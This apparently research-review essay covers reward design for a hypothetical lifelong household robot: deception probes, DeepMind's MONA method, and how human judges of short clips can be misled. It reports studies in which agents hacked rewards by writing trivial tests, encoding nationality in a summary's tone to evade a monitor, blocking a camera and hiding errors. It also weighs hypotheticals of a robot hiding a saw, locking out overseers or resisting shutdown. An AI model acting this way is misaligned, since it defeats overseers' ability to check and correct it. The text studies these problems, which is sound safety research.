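Byrnes describes high-functioning sociopaths he has known who understood the world, made elaborate plans and could answer questions about ethics correctly, but weren't moved by ethics. He takes this as evidence that social instincts are separate from intelligence, so an AGI wouldn't develop them just by becoming smarter. These cases also point to a risk in his own proposal, because engineers who got the social drives wrong might not notice if the AGI was still capable and discussed ethics fluently.

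Sympathy also has side effects in people who have plenty of it. Another person's suffering feels unpleasant, and helping is only one way to stop the feeling. It may be easier to look away, or to decide that the sufferer is an enemy or less than human. A robot with sympathy reward could learn to spend less time thinking about an unhappy resident.

The robot might also help too forcefully. Sympathy gives people some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, and Byrnes thinks they mostly resist because approval reward discourages it. The robot would need a similar balance between the two. It would also need to care about the right people's approval, because approval reward can make someone honest or ruthless, depending on which their friends admire.

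### Do values come from culture and learning instead?

Cannell thinks the brain has fewer innate drives than Byrnes proposes. In replies printed alongside Byrnes's text, he argues that infants learn mainly from curiosity, from predicting what they will sense, and from *empowerment*, which roughly means having many options in the future. On his view, young children discover that their parents' beliefs greatly affect what they are allowed to do, so they try to influence those beliefs. He concludes that the desire for status grows out of a general desire for control, and that the brain needs no separate drive for it.

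Byrnes replies that infants can't realistically work out which actions will empower them. Even adults often do things that increase their power without understanding why. A quick-tempered person may benefit because others learn not to cross them, but they don't get angry for that purpose. Cannell answers that a baby learns to control its own limbs through the same general signal, which doesn't distinguish between limbs and other people's minds.

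Byrnes and Cannell also disagree about why people like pictures of landscapes with trees and water. Byrnes suspects an innate response to some simple visual pattern, while Cannell thinks curiosity is enough to explain it. Neither theory makes sharp predictions about which pictures people will display, so the two did not resolve the disagreement.

The dispute matters less for AGI than it might seem. Cannell accepts that altruism has some innate support, and he wants researchers to reverse-engineer it and test it on agents in simulated worlds. He also has his own version of Byrnes's mechanism, in which a crude innate detector tends to fire at the same time as a learned concept, and the correlation helps the brain connect the two. Byrnes expects about thirty innate social reactions and guesses that Cannell expects about five. If Cannell is right, engineers have less to do, but the work is otherwise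 much the same.

In a 2023 essay that Byrnes quotes in *Against empathy-by-default*, Beren Millidge argues that empathy is a natural consequence of learned reward models and didn't have to evolve for its social benefits. If so, a lifelong agent might develop some empathy without any special drive. Byrnes answers that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. His spider argument applies here too. If only the agent's own pain brings negative reward, any distress it feels at other people's pain should fade as it learns the difference. This is a good reply for an agent that never stops learning, but it doesn't rule out empathy in an agent whose values have stopped changing.

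### Reward models that read internal states

Engineers could keep human labels but let the reward model see more than visible behavior. For example, they could record the robot's internal activity in experiments where they know whether it is being deceptive. They could then train a small network, called a *probe*, to recognize deception from that activity. The reward would become

reward = clip score − λ · d

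where d is the probe's estimate of deception, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With nobody looking behind the fridge, hiding crumbs was worth 1 to the robot and sweeping properly 0.8. If λ is 0.5 and the probe recognizes the deception with certainty, hiding crumbs is worth only 0.5, and the robot sweeps.

The robot might find a way to hide crumbs without triggering the probe. Without the penalty, hiding them would be worth 1 again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly trains a system to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training "the most forbidden technique", because developers need the detector to find out when a model is misbehaving. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends research on these methods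 but describes the same worry, that the training will be fragile and ruin the tools for auditing models.

Byrnes accepts this argument for language models. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he argues that a brain-like agent might avoid the most direct form of the problem, because its beliefs and desires are stored separately and learned differently. The world model learns by predicting what will happen, while the reward directly trains only the value function. If the probe reads only the world model, a penalty for deception doesn't directly train the world model to represent deception differently.

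A week later, Byrnes added a correction. If the robot has already thought of two ways to deceive the resident and only one triggers the probe, the reward will make the other more common, even though the reward didn't create it. The robot could also reach an undetectable plan gradually, if each step toward it earned a little more reward than the last. Over thirty years, the robot would have plenty of time to come across such a plan by chance. Byrnes still thinks the approach deserves research, but he accepts that it might not work at all.

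One commenter on his post suggested protecting the probe with *gradient routing*, which restricts a training signal to chosen parts of a network, so that the penalty would change a language model's desires without changing its beliefs. It isn't clear that a language model stores the two in separate parameters. Another commenter suggested recalculating the probe throughout training so that it would follow any change in how the model represents deception. This commenter conceded that the model might still encode deception in a form too complicated for a simple probe to read.

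Engineers could also copy the brain's proposed timing and update the probe only when they know the truth, for instance after someone has moved the fridge to check. At other times, the probe would keep scoring the robot's thoughts without learning from them, because otherwise every deception that nobody caught would enter the training data as an example of honesty. The brain's predictors have an advantage, because pain, hunger and encounters with other people supply new labels throughout life, while people would have to keep checking on the robot to supply new labels for the probe.

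## The case for human approval of single steps instead of long-run reward

Byrnes wants a reward that responds to an agent's thoughts, because a judge who sees only behavior will miss some misconduct. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), to prevent some of that misconduct even when the judge misses it. An overseer, either a person or a trained model, scores each step by predicting how useful it will be in the long run. The agent learns to maximize only the score of its next step, and later events never change that score.

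In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) aim to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns undeserved reward through a combination of steps, none of which would be enough by itself. For example, a household robot might turn the kitchen camera to the wall and then push the crumbs behind the fridge. MONA does not address single-step hacks, such as flattering the user, which the team argues are easier to detect and usually less dangerous. Over many steps, an agent has more chances to tamper with the evidence or to reach situations that people don't understand.

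Paul Christiano wrote about "approval-directed agents" in 2014, and other researchers have discussed similar schemes as *process-based supervision*, which means judging how an agent works instead of the results it gets. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a post from the research organization Ought, urged developers to move toward it. But many systems that score each step still train the agent on the sum of the scores over the whole task, which MONA does not do. An agent trained on the sum learns steps that look good and also set up a high reward later.

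### Two update targets

The two methods nudge the agent's value estimates toward different targets:

Ordinary reinforcement learning: r + γV(s′)

MONA: r + A(s, a)

Here r is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the agent's estimate of future reward, and A(s, a) is the overseer's approval of taking action a in situation s. Both targets account for the future, but MONA's does so through the overseer's forecast instead of through rewards the agent has received.

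Suppose hiding crumbs is worth 1 to the robot when the camera faces the wall, and sweeping properly is worth 0.8. Turning the camera brings no immediate reward, but with γ at 0.9 its ordinary target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the robot learns to turn the camera. Under MONA, the overseer might give 0.8 to starting to sweep and 0.1 to turning the camera, which has no obvious purpose. The robot then learns to sweep, and the overseer doesn't need to work out how the camera relates to the crumbs. If the camera already faced the wall, however, hiding the crumbs would take only one step, and the result would depend on how the overseer judged that step.

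Farquhar and colleagues also prove that an ordinary agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence every later situation and reward in the task, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the current step's result, reward and approval. A MONA agent may still try to make a bad step look good, but training gives it no reason to set up a later deception.

This partly answers Byrnes's argument about getting caught. If a scanner penalizes an ordinary agent for making money by emailing malicious software, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because the emails still bring in money. A MONA agent gets no reward from money that arrives later, and compressing the code looks no more useful to the overseer than leaving it alone.

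A reward model can supply the approval. Raters would compare two proposed next steps instead of two clips of finished behavior, and engineers would fit the model to their choices in the usual way. The score must not depend on what the step led to.

### Three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments. In the two that used language models, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also affected training on the first.

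In one environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but was not told to check that they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested a list that was already in order and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Across ten runs per method, the ordinary agents earned more training reward than the MONA agents but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Because the model could already code well, the team had told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, which makes the setting somewhat artificial.

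The MONA agent's good behavior also depended on the judge. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, pointed out that a judge of correctness alone would score ten easy tests as highly as ten thorough ones, because the easy tests are all correct too. Lindner, who worked on MONA, replied that the judge probably favored thorough tests a little without being told to, as a person would. MONA works best with an overseer who at least slightly prefers the honest step, though the overseer doesn't need to be able to spot the hack.

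The loan environment tested whether an agent would hide its reasoning. The agent summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could earn an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

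The MONA agents scored about as well as is possible without using nationality. The ordinary agents beat that limit, though a monitor found almost no mention of nationality. They had learned to convey it through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the team switched only the nationality, the ordinary agents' performance fell sharply and the MONA agents' did not. In one run, the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the results were much the same. So this experiment is good evidence for cutting off later rewards, but it provides little evidence about the value of approval.

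Camera Dropbox is a toy world on a four-by-four grid. The agent should push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the game. If it blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both boxes and score twice. Agents that planned only one step ahead, guided by accurate approval, pushed in one box as intended, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. With random errors added to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to finish the job. Even with large errors, at least one planning horizon let the agent finish the job without learning to block the camera.

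The team tried a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other at auctions, but the results were inconclusive because the ordinary agents never settled into the collusion that MONA was meant to prevent.

### When the overseer is a trained model

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a program that was given the intended behavior. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced that program with two small classifiers trained on examples. One predicted the probability that a step belonged to intended behavior, the other predicted the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

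| Agent in Camera Dropbox | Hacked the reward | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The top two rows use data that the DeepMind team released, so they confirm the published result without repeating the training. Heath trained the learned-approval agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setup once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it. This is the most relevant experiment so far for anyone who wants to use a reward model as the overseer, but it settles very little, since longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back.

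### How approval can go wrong

Overseers could try to improve their forecasts by checking what a step leads to. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues had a separate, frozen model make the decision from each summary and used its score as the approval. The hacking came back, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model.

They describe a range of ways to produce approval. The safest and most restrictive is for overseers to ask whether the step would help them finish the job themselves. Overseers could instead ask whether it would help the agent finish, which allows for skills the overseers don't have. They could also consult a prediction market, run a simulation, or play out the whole task and use the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. The team expects safety to fall and observed reward to rise along this range.

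Filan sees a danger when an overseer can tell that a step will lead to a good result but not that it will do so in a bad way. A trader in a prediction market might notice that the tone of a loan summary gives away the applicant's nationality and correctly bet on a high score. The market would then approve the hack. Filan also describes an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo, in which a reader might approve the opening paragraph of an AI's book because the book seems likely to sell, without realizing that the book will turn into propaganda for AI.

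Lindner accepts that the best possible strategy under MONA could include such hacks, but he thinks training is unlikely to find them because the early steps would have to look good for reasons unrelated to the later hack. This seems plausible for an agent that starts without long-term aims, but it is less reassuring if the agent already has such aims and can choose its steps to serve them.

### What the agent gives up

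Byrnes agrees that the method solves the narrow problem it was designed for. His main objection, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (revised 2025), is that it could make a brain-like AGI nearly useless. At worst, he writes, "this kind of AGI just plain can't do anything of significance".

He asks the reader to imagine an employee who believes, while writing each email, that the world will end just before it is sent. The boss will then judge whether sending it would have been a good idea. The employee cares only about that verdict, not about whether anyone would have replied, and so cares less about consequences than even a lazy human employee does.

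Such an employee would be bad at using knowledge the boss lacks. Suppose an AI has spent months designing an airplane and proposes to ask the bolt supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel. This could be the most important question in the project, but an overseer would need to know most of what the AI has learned to recognize that. Byrnes adds that the overseer has to pick the useful proposal out of perhaps a million that look similar, since the agent isn't trying to advance the project.

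Requests for information are even harder to judge. If the AI asks to buy a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure of a rule, the overseer can't check whether it really is unsure. Training will therefore favor questions that seem useful to the overseer over those that would resolve the AI's confusion.

The DeepMind researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, and they acknowledge that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way because human experts didn't foresee its value. Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks that example is too pessimistic. Lee Sedol and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Some openings that Go programs discovered did look bad to people, but looking about ten moves ahead, in a game of around 200, was often enough to show why they worked.

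Lindner expects that MONA could still produce agents well above human level, since he finds it much easier to judge a research proposal than to write one. Farquhar and colleagues support this with a theorem. Let π be the overseer's own way of doing the task, and let the approval of each step equal the reward the overseer would go on to earn by taking over afterward. Then, from any situation s,

V_MONA(s) ≥ V_π(s)

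so the agent earns at least as much reward as the overseer would. The agent improves on the overseer by picking the best available step each time, even if the overseer would never have thought of it.

The theorem requires accurate forecasts, which the overseer in Byrnes's airplane example can't make. His objection is therefore strongest for long projects in which the agent learns much more than its overseer, and fairly weak for cooking or cleaning. He acknowledges that thorough reviews with help from other AIs would reduce this gap in knowledge. He also worries that his objections may have good answers he hasn't found. Filan suggested training a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's judgment of each position, to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea, which would directly test how much performance is lost by using approval instead of long-run reward.

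Engineers can also compromise by letting the agent optimize over several steps. A longer horizon usually, but not always, makes an agent more capable and gives it more room for reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues construct a simple decision problem in which an agent earns 91 if it looks one step ahead and −91 if it looks two steps ahead. Engineers therefore can't rely on a general rule to choose a safe horizon.

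### Can a lifelong learner have short-term values?

A brain-like agent chooses plans with a value function that it keeps for life, and MONA doesn't require engineers to remove that function. In the version Byrnes describes, the agent can think for hours in a sealed-off environment before proposing a step, and temporal difference updates apply only within that period. The value function still learns which lines of thought lead to approved proposals and keeps that knowledge for years, but it never learns from reward that arrives after the step.

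If the resident wants apples, an ordinary household robot could learn to value planting a tree for the fruit it will bear years later. A MONA robot would plant the tree and water it each time because the resident approves of each of those steps. The thirty-year plan would have to exist in the resident's mind or in a reward model trained to predict what she would want. If the robot noticed that the soil was too wet for apple trees and the resident had not, it would have a reason to tell her only if it expected her to approve of the warning.

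Byrnes's second objection, which he holds less strongly, is that the robot's values might not stay this short-term. To predict the resident's approval, the robot benefits from predicting apples, since she approves of steps that she expects to produce them. Its learned value for a plan might therefore take the form

value = w₁ × (expected approval of the next step) + w₂ × (expected apples in later years)

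If the resident has always approved of exactly the steps that lead to apples, we can't tell from her scores whether the robot values her approval, the apples or both. Byrnes thinks a brain-like agent tends to keep the first value function it finds that fits its past rewards. A robot that puts a large weight w₂ on apples would have a long-term goal even though it was never trained on later rewards.

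Suppose the resident then decides to cut down the tree. The robot might hide her saw, and her disapproval would start to reduce w₂. Byrnes accepts that training discourages an agent from giving up immediate approval for a later benefit, but he again worries about an irreversible first act, such as locking the overseers out. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge a similar risk in *MONA*, a blog post with the same short title as the paper. An agent might choose a single step that commits its future self to its own goals, even though nothing in its training rewards this.

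The experiments don't show whether such desires would develop. The language-model tasks had two steps each, and a game of Camera Dropbox lasted at most 50. The most relevant result for a lifelong agent is that MONA could undo an existing habit. The DeepMind team started a neural network with a policy that always blocked the camera, and it learned the intended behavior in about as many training steps as a network starting from scratch. That network couldn't foresee the retraining, because it had no learned world model, and it had no way to prevent it.

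## Whether judgments of short clips can capture long-run behavior

MONA's overseer has to forecast where a step will lead. The contractors who judged Atari clips in 2017 had nearly the opposite instruction, to judge only what they could see in one or two seconds of play. Much of what matters in a household robot's behavior takes far longer to show. Suppose the robot notices that the resident enjoys salty dinners and keeps cooking them. Every clip of a dinner gets a high score because she eats happily, but six months later her blood pressure has risen and she gets dizzy on the stairs.

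Short clips might still be enough. A clip of the resident clutching the banister would get a low score, and the robot's value function could learn to connect that score with the dinners. Raters would only have to judge each moment, because the robot would do the forecasting. This works only if raters score what happens within the clip, without guessing what comes next, and recognize the harm when it arrives. Researchers have found reasons to doubt that raters do either.

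### How long a clip should be

Christiano and colleagues tried different clip lengths for *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Each comparison of longer clips helped the reward model more, but helped less per frame. With very short clips, raters needed a while just to understand the situation. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The team tried to choose the shortest clips for which this was true, and settled on one to two seconds. They chose that length to save raters' time, so we can't infer from it how long a person needs to watch a robot to know whether it is behaving well.

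When the team used single frames instead of clips on the robot tasks, performance dropped so much that they would have needed many more comparisons to make up for it. On Atari, they often found longer clips easier to judge because they gave more context.

Clips of one or two seconds may have given people too little context in Qbert. The team suggests that short clips of this game are confusing, which may be why the agent trained on human labels never beat the first level. Synthetic labels eventually worked with clips of the same length, so the clips contained enough information for a program that could read the points. People probably had trouble interpreting them. The human result comes from a single run, though, so it might also have been bad luck.

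Clips in newer studies are still short. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used human ratings of clips of the one-legged robot Hopper. The researchers found 50 steps too short to judge its behavior, so they allowed up to 200. They set that limit because much longer clips tend to make reward learning harder. In *STAIR* (2025), the researchers themselves judged clips of one or two seconds. Long clips are hard to learn from partly because the rater gives one answer for the whole clip. If a clip covered a month in one-second steps, the reward model would have to spread that answer over 2.6 million steps.

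### What a judge is scoring

The formula that turns choices into rewards, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that a judge adds up the reward within each clip and usually picks the larger sum. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by *regret* instead, meaning how far the behavior falls short of the best available. When every action has a certain outcome,

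regret = V\*(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V\*(end)]

where V\* is the value of a situation to an agent that acts as well as possible from then on. A clip without mistakes has a regret of zero.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, suggest that judges mentally fill in what follows. A clip's score is then

sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)

where V is the future reward that the judge expects, rightly or wrongly.

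These rules can give different answers even for a simple task. A robot stands on the third square in a row of seven. Reaching the goal on the seventh square gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. Each move gives a reward of −1, and a coin on the second square gives a reward of 1 the first time the robot reaches it. The best plan is to walk straight to the goal, for a total reward of 10 − 4 = 6.

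In the coin clip, the robot moves two squares left, collecting the coin on the way, and stops at the wall. Its rewards add up to −1, and it could still earn 4 by walking back to the goal. In the goal clip, it moves two squares right. Its rewards add up to −2, and it could still earn 8.

| How the judge scores | Coin clip | Goal clip | Chance of choosing the goal clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | −1 | −2 | 27% |
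| Regret (lower is better) | 6 − (−1 + 4) = 3 | 6 − (−2 + 8) = 0 | 95% |
| Imagined future, correct beliefs | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 8 = 6 | 95% |
| Imagined future, judge thinks the wall is a passage to the goal | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 8 = 6 | 12% |

The last row adapts an example from Marklund and Van Roy in which the judge believes that a robot leaving one side of the grid reappears on the other.

Knox and colleagues tested whether summed reward or regret better predicts people's preferences. They taught online workers a delivery game, including what each coin, roadblock and sheep was worth, and collected 1,812 usable preferences from 50 of them. Regret predicted the answers better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that regret gave people's actual answers a typical probability of about 57 percent and summed reward about 54 percent,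 so neither rule predicted individual choices well. The regret rule led to near-optimal play more often when there were few preferences to learn from, and both rules led to it when there were many.

People may prefer a clip with a lower total reward even when they can see the totals. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot clips with each clip's total reward displayed above it. In some comparisons, most of them chose the clip with the lower total because a high-scoring clip can look clumsy or indirect.

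Marklund and Van Roy also cite the 2017 robot experiments as evidence that judges anticipate the future, because the learned reward functions seemed to assign reward to behavior that usually comes before a success. This evidence is weak because Christiano's team offered that explanation for a result with synthetic labels, and the program that produced those labels used only the reward within each clip. The Enduro raters are a better example, since they preferred cars that were catching up but had not yet passed anyone.

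Engineers could also train the judges to fit the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught ten people to add up a clip's rewards and another ten to work out its regret. Each group followed its rule significantly more closely than untrained people did. When the team repeated the training and then switched to a different game, only the training in summed reward still had a clear effect, perhaps because calculating regret had tired people out. Untrained people still fitted the regret rule better than the group trained in summed reward fitted the summed-reward rule.

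Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" also made people slightly more likely to choose by summed reward. The 2017 instruction to judge only what was visible may have had the same effect. But everyone in these delivery-game studies had learned exactly what each event was worth, and nobody has such exact values for housework.

### When the formula misreads the judge

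Suppose judges choose the goal clip because they see where the robot is heading, but the training program assumes that they are adding up rewards. To fit their choices, the reward model has to give the goal clip the higher total, although its steps actually earned less. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that if judges follow regret, the model learns each step's *advantage*:

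A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

Here Q\* is the highest total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s. The best action has an advantage of zero, and all worse actions have negative advantages. In the example, both steps to the right have an advantage of 0, while the steps to the left have advantages of −1 and −2.

Treating advantages as rewards does surprisingly little harm. If the model learns them exactly, the same behavior remains optimal. In simulations, agents also learned faster than from the true reward, because each step's score already reflected its long-term consequences. This may explain why the standard formula works well even though it describes people poorly. This approach could also help with harms that develop slowly. A rater who knows about salt and blood pressure might mark down the first salty dinner, so the robot could learn to avoid such meals without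 waiting six months for the harm to appear.

In practice, the model learns advantages only approximately, and a constant error in every step's score can do a lot of damage. Comparisons between clips of equal length depend only on differences in score, so the model could add 1.1 to every step and still predict the same answers. A step toward the goal would then score 1.1 and a step back −0.9. A robot that paced back and forth would gain 0.2 per round trip forever, while reaching the goal would stop the reward. If the model instead subtracted a constant from every step, the robot would learn to finish too soon.

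Knox's team used 90 small grids with synthetic labels to compare agents that treated the learned advantages as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest advantage. Performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the agent that did better was the one predicted from a bias for or against finishing the task. Including zero-reward steps from after the end of a task reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

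A task that never ends avoids this problem, because a constant added to the reward at every step raises the value of every plan equally. The household robot's working life can end, though, because somebody can switch it off. An accidental bonus for every second of operation would give the robot a reason to prevent that.

Mistaken judges cause a different problem. The judge who believes in the passage picks the coin clip 88 percent of the time. An agent that knows the wall is solid, and assumes the judge knows it too, would conclude that the first square is valuable in itself. Marklund and Van Roy make the same point about chess. A person may prefer clips in which a player captures the opponent's queen only because this usually helps the player win, so an agent should learn to value winning.

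They address this by fitting two functions to the choices, one for the reward and one for the judge's expectations, and giving the agent only the reward. They prove that this recovers the judge's goals under certain conditions, even if the judge is wrong about how the world works. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same rule for how people choose. Separating the reward from the expectations is attractive for a lifelong agent because the robot could replace a rater's poor forecast about salt with a better one of its own.

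Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated judges who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 25-square grid but disagreed about whether it could pass through walls. The method recovered their shared goal from either judge's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range, and more when the judge's expectations carried more weight. Comparing clips that end in the same place sped up learning, because the expectations cancel out. The proof also assumes that the judge expects any clip's effect on the future to fade eventually. Some effects are permanent, such as breaking wedding china, so the guarantee doesn't cover some of the cases where a forecast matters most.

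### Judges who see only part of what happened

A judge can also be wrong about what has already happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. If no error appears, the judge can't tell whether the installation failed. Suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure −1, and a judge who sees no error believes there is an 80 percent chance that the installation succeeded. The judge then gives a hidden failure 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 and a reported one −1, so an assistant trained on these judgments learns to hide errors.

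A suspicious judge causes the opposite problem. If the judge puts the chance of success at only 20 percent when no error appears, a real success gets −0.6. The assistant might then produce a long log to prove that it succeeded. If reading the log reduces the value of the result to 0.7, the judge still prefers this to seeing no log, although a success without the log would have been worth more. Lang and colleagues call this behavior *overjustification* and the opposite one *deceptive inflation*. They prove that when there is no randomness in what the judge sees, an agent that maximizes apparent reward but not true reward must do at least one of the two.

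This result supports Byrnes's claim that undetected misconduct earns reward, and it holds even if the agent has no long-term plans. It also shows that judges' assumptions about what they can't see matter, as well as their ability to detect misconduct. A judge who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaves would not overrate it on average, but Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

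Engineers could specify in the training program what the judge can see and is likely to believe about the rest. In proof-of-concept experiments, Lang and colleagues found that this can improve performance. In some cases the judge's choices then reveal the true reward, while in others they leave enough ambiguity for the agent to do very badly. A household robot's engineers would need to know what the resident believes about every room she isn't in. Short clips make this harder because they also hide whatever happened before they began.

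### Waiting for the outcome

Raters who wait for the outcome don't have to guess it. For this reason, Silver and Sutton want rewards based on results, such as a blood pressure reading. *RLHS* (2025) applies a similar idea to chatbots that advise people on what to buy. Users who rate the advice on the spot are partly rating their own expectations, so a chatbot can raise its ratings by making users too optimistic. In RLHS, the user makes a decision, a model simulates what happens next, and a person or another language model gives feedback after seeing the result.

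The simulation avoids the wait, but the judgment is only as accurate as the simulation. If the simulation leaves out blood pressure, the salty dinners will still look fine in hindsight.

*ReLiveGym* (2026) runs agents through weeks of recorded events and gives them feedback on what actually happened. After each simulated day, a program adds the agent's earlier commitments, their settled outcomes and statistics such as the number of false alarms to its memory. In another version, three agents run in parallel and the system accepts only the commitments of whichever has done best so far. In both versions a program can score the outcomes, so no person has to judge them. The replay also compresses weeks into a much shorter run, which isn't possible with a resident's health.

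By the time the resident's blood pressure is measured, the robot has cooked about 180 dinners. The reading doesn't show whether her blood pressure rose because of the food, the lack of exercise or her age, or which dinners contributed. A late judgment is better informed, but it comes after the harm and is harder for the robot to learn from.

### Longer clips, summaries and memory

Longer clips replace part of the judge's forecast with things the judge has seen. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, work out the trade-off for judges who add to each clip's rewards an estimate of how the current agent will do afterward. With probability 1 − δ, the error in estimating the agent's performance is at most

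[1/(1 − γ)] · √(L · log(2/δ)/N) + γ^(L−1) · ν

where L is the clip length in steps, N is the number of steps that the judge can watch in total, and ν is the largest possible error in the judge's forecast. Longer clips increase the first term, because the judge sees fewer of them, and reduce the second, because the forecast starts later and counts for less.

For a robot with long-term goals, lengthening the clip hardly shrinks the second term, the forecasting term. If each step takes a second and a reward a year away is discounted to a little over a third of an immediate one, an hour-long clip would reduce that term by about 0.01 percent. Halving it would take a clip of more than eight months.

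In simulations with a running robot, the best clip length was longer the more the judge could watch, as the formula predicts. SP3O's advantage over methods that compare whole runs also tended to grow with the length of the task. But the judge was a program that answered every question 50 times. Its forecast was the actual rewards from the rest of each run, which is part of the reason short clips worked well.

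People have judged longer stretches of behavior. Torne's annotators, for example, compared complete attempts at folding shorts. This works for tasks short enough to watch on video. Nobody can watch two versions of a month's housework, so Leike and colleagues proposed assistants that summarize long work for the judge.

Summaries are easier to compare than months of footage, but whoever writes a summary controls what the judge sees. A robot that summarized its own month of behavior could learn which details to leave out, much as the ordinary agents in the MONA loan experiment learned to slant their summaries. Lang's proofs assume that agents can't directly choose what the judge observes, so they don't cover this case.

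Engineers could also let the reward depend on history. A robot that hands the resident twenty dollars looks the same in a clip whether it found the money behind the sofa or took it from her purse the day before. The Atari reward model took only four frames as input at a time, but Christiano and colleagues noted that a network with memory could score the whole sequence of observations. Assmus and colleagues mention later models of this kind, though SP3O doesn't test them. Memory would help only if the raters also knew where the money came from, because the reward model learns what matters from their answers.

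The remaining remedy is to let the agent's value function link short judgments together. This worked in 2017, when human raters who judged clips a second or two long trained agents to play whole games of Pong. A Pong agent repeats the same kinds of mistakes and successes thousands of times, so its value estimates have many chances to improve. But if six months pass between the dinners and the dizziness, the robot can go through that sequence only sixty times in thirty years, and the resident might die during the first few.

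A brain-like agent could learn much faster by using its world model. If it read that salt raises blood pressure, it could imagine the resident on the stairs and, that same evening, lower the value it assigns to salty dinners. The reward model would then have to correctly score an imagined event that no rater had seen.

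## Whether a reward model stays accurate as the agent's world model grows

A reward model that judges the household robot well at first could become inaccurate over thirty years for four reasons. The robot would meet new situations, such as a baby in the house. Engineers would retrain the reward model, so the same clip would get a different score. The robot's concepts would change as it learned more about the world. The resident's preferences would also change.

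### New situations

In one experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout it, and the agents did poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

The team's explanation is that an agent encounters different situations as it improves, so a reward model trained on early play captures only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong misses nearly every ball and hardly ever scores, so clips of its play contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad but very little about scoring. An agent that maximizes the resulting reward has no reason to end the volley. Similarly, if the robot's first clips mostly showed broken plates, it might learn to leave the dishes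 alone.

In the full system, people kept answering questions throughout training, but the number of answers per step fell by about half each time the number of steps doubled. This schedule makes sense for a game that has fewer surprises as the agent gets better. But in a home, the biggest change might come in year twenty, when the same schedule would supply answers at a twentieth of the rate at the end of year one.

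A reward model can also become worse at training new agents once nearly all the clips show skilled behavior. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained reward models alongside a simulated running robot, froze them and used them to train new agents from scratch. When the original agent trained for longer between rounds of questions, with the same number of comparisons, it ran better but the new agents did worse. Most of the clips then showed good running, and the team suspects this left the reward model with too little data on the range between bad and good running, where a beginner needs guidance.

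McKinney's team also built a simple two-room world where the true reward came from staying in the inside room. The original agents rarely went outside, so the comparisons hardly constrained the scores there, and a single network sometimes gave unvisited places very high scores. Some new agents pursued those scores and earned almost no true reward. When the team averaged five networks instead, every new agent did at least as well as the original. It is hard to say how large the problem would be in a home, because these were small simulations with synthetic labels, and in the simplest worlds longer training between questions made no significant difference.

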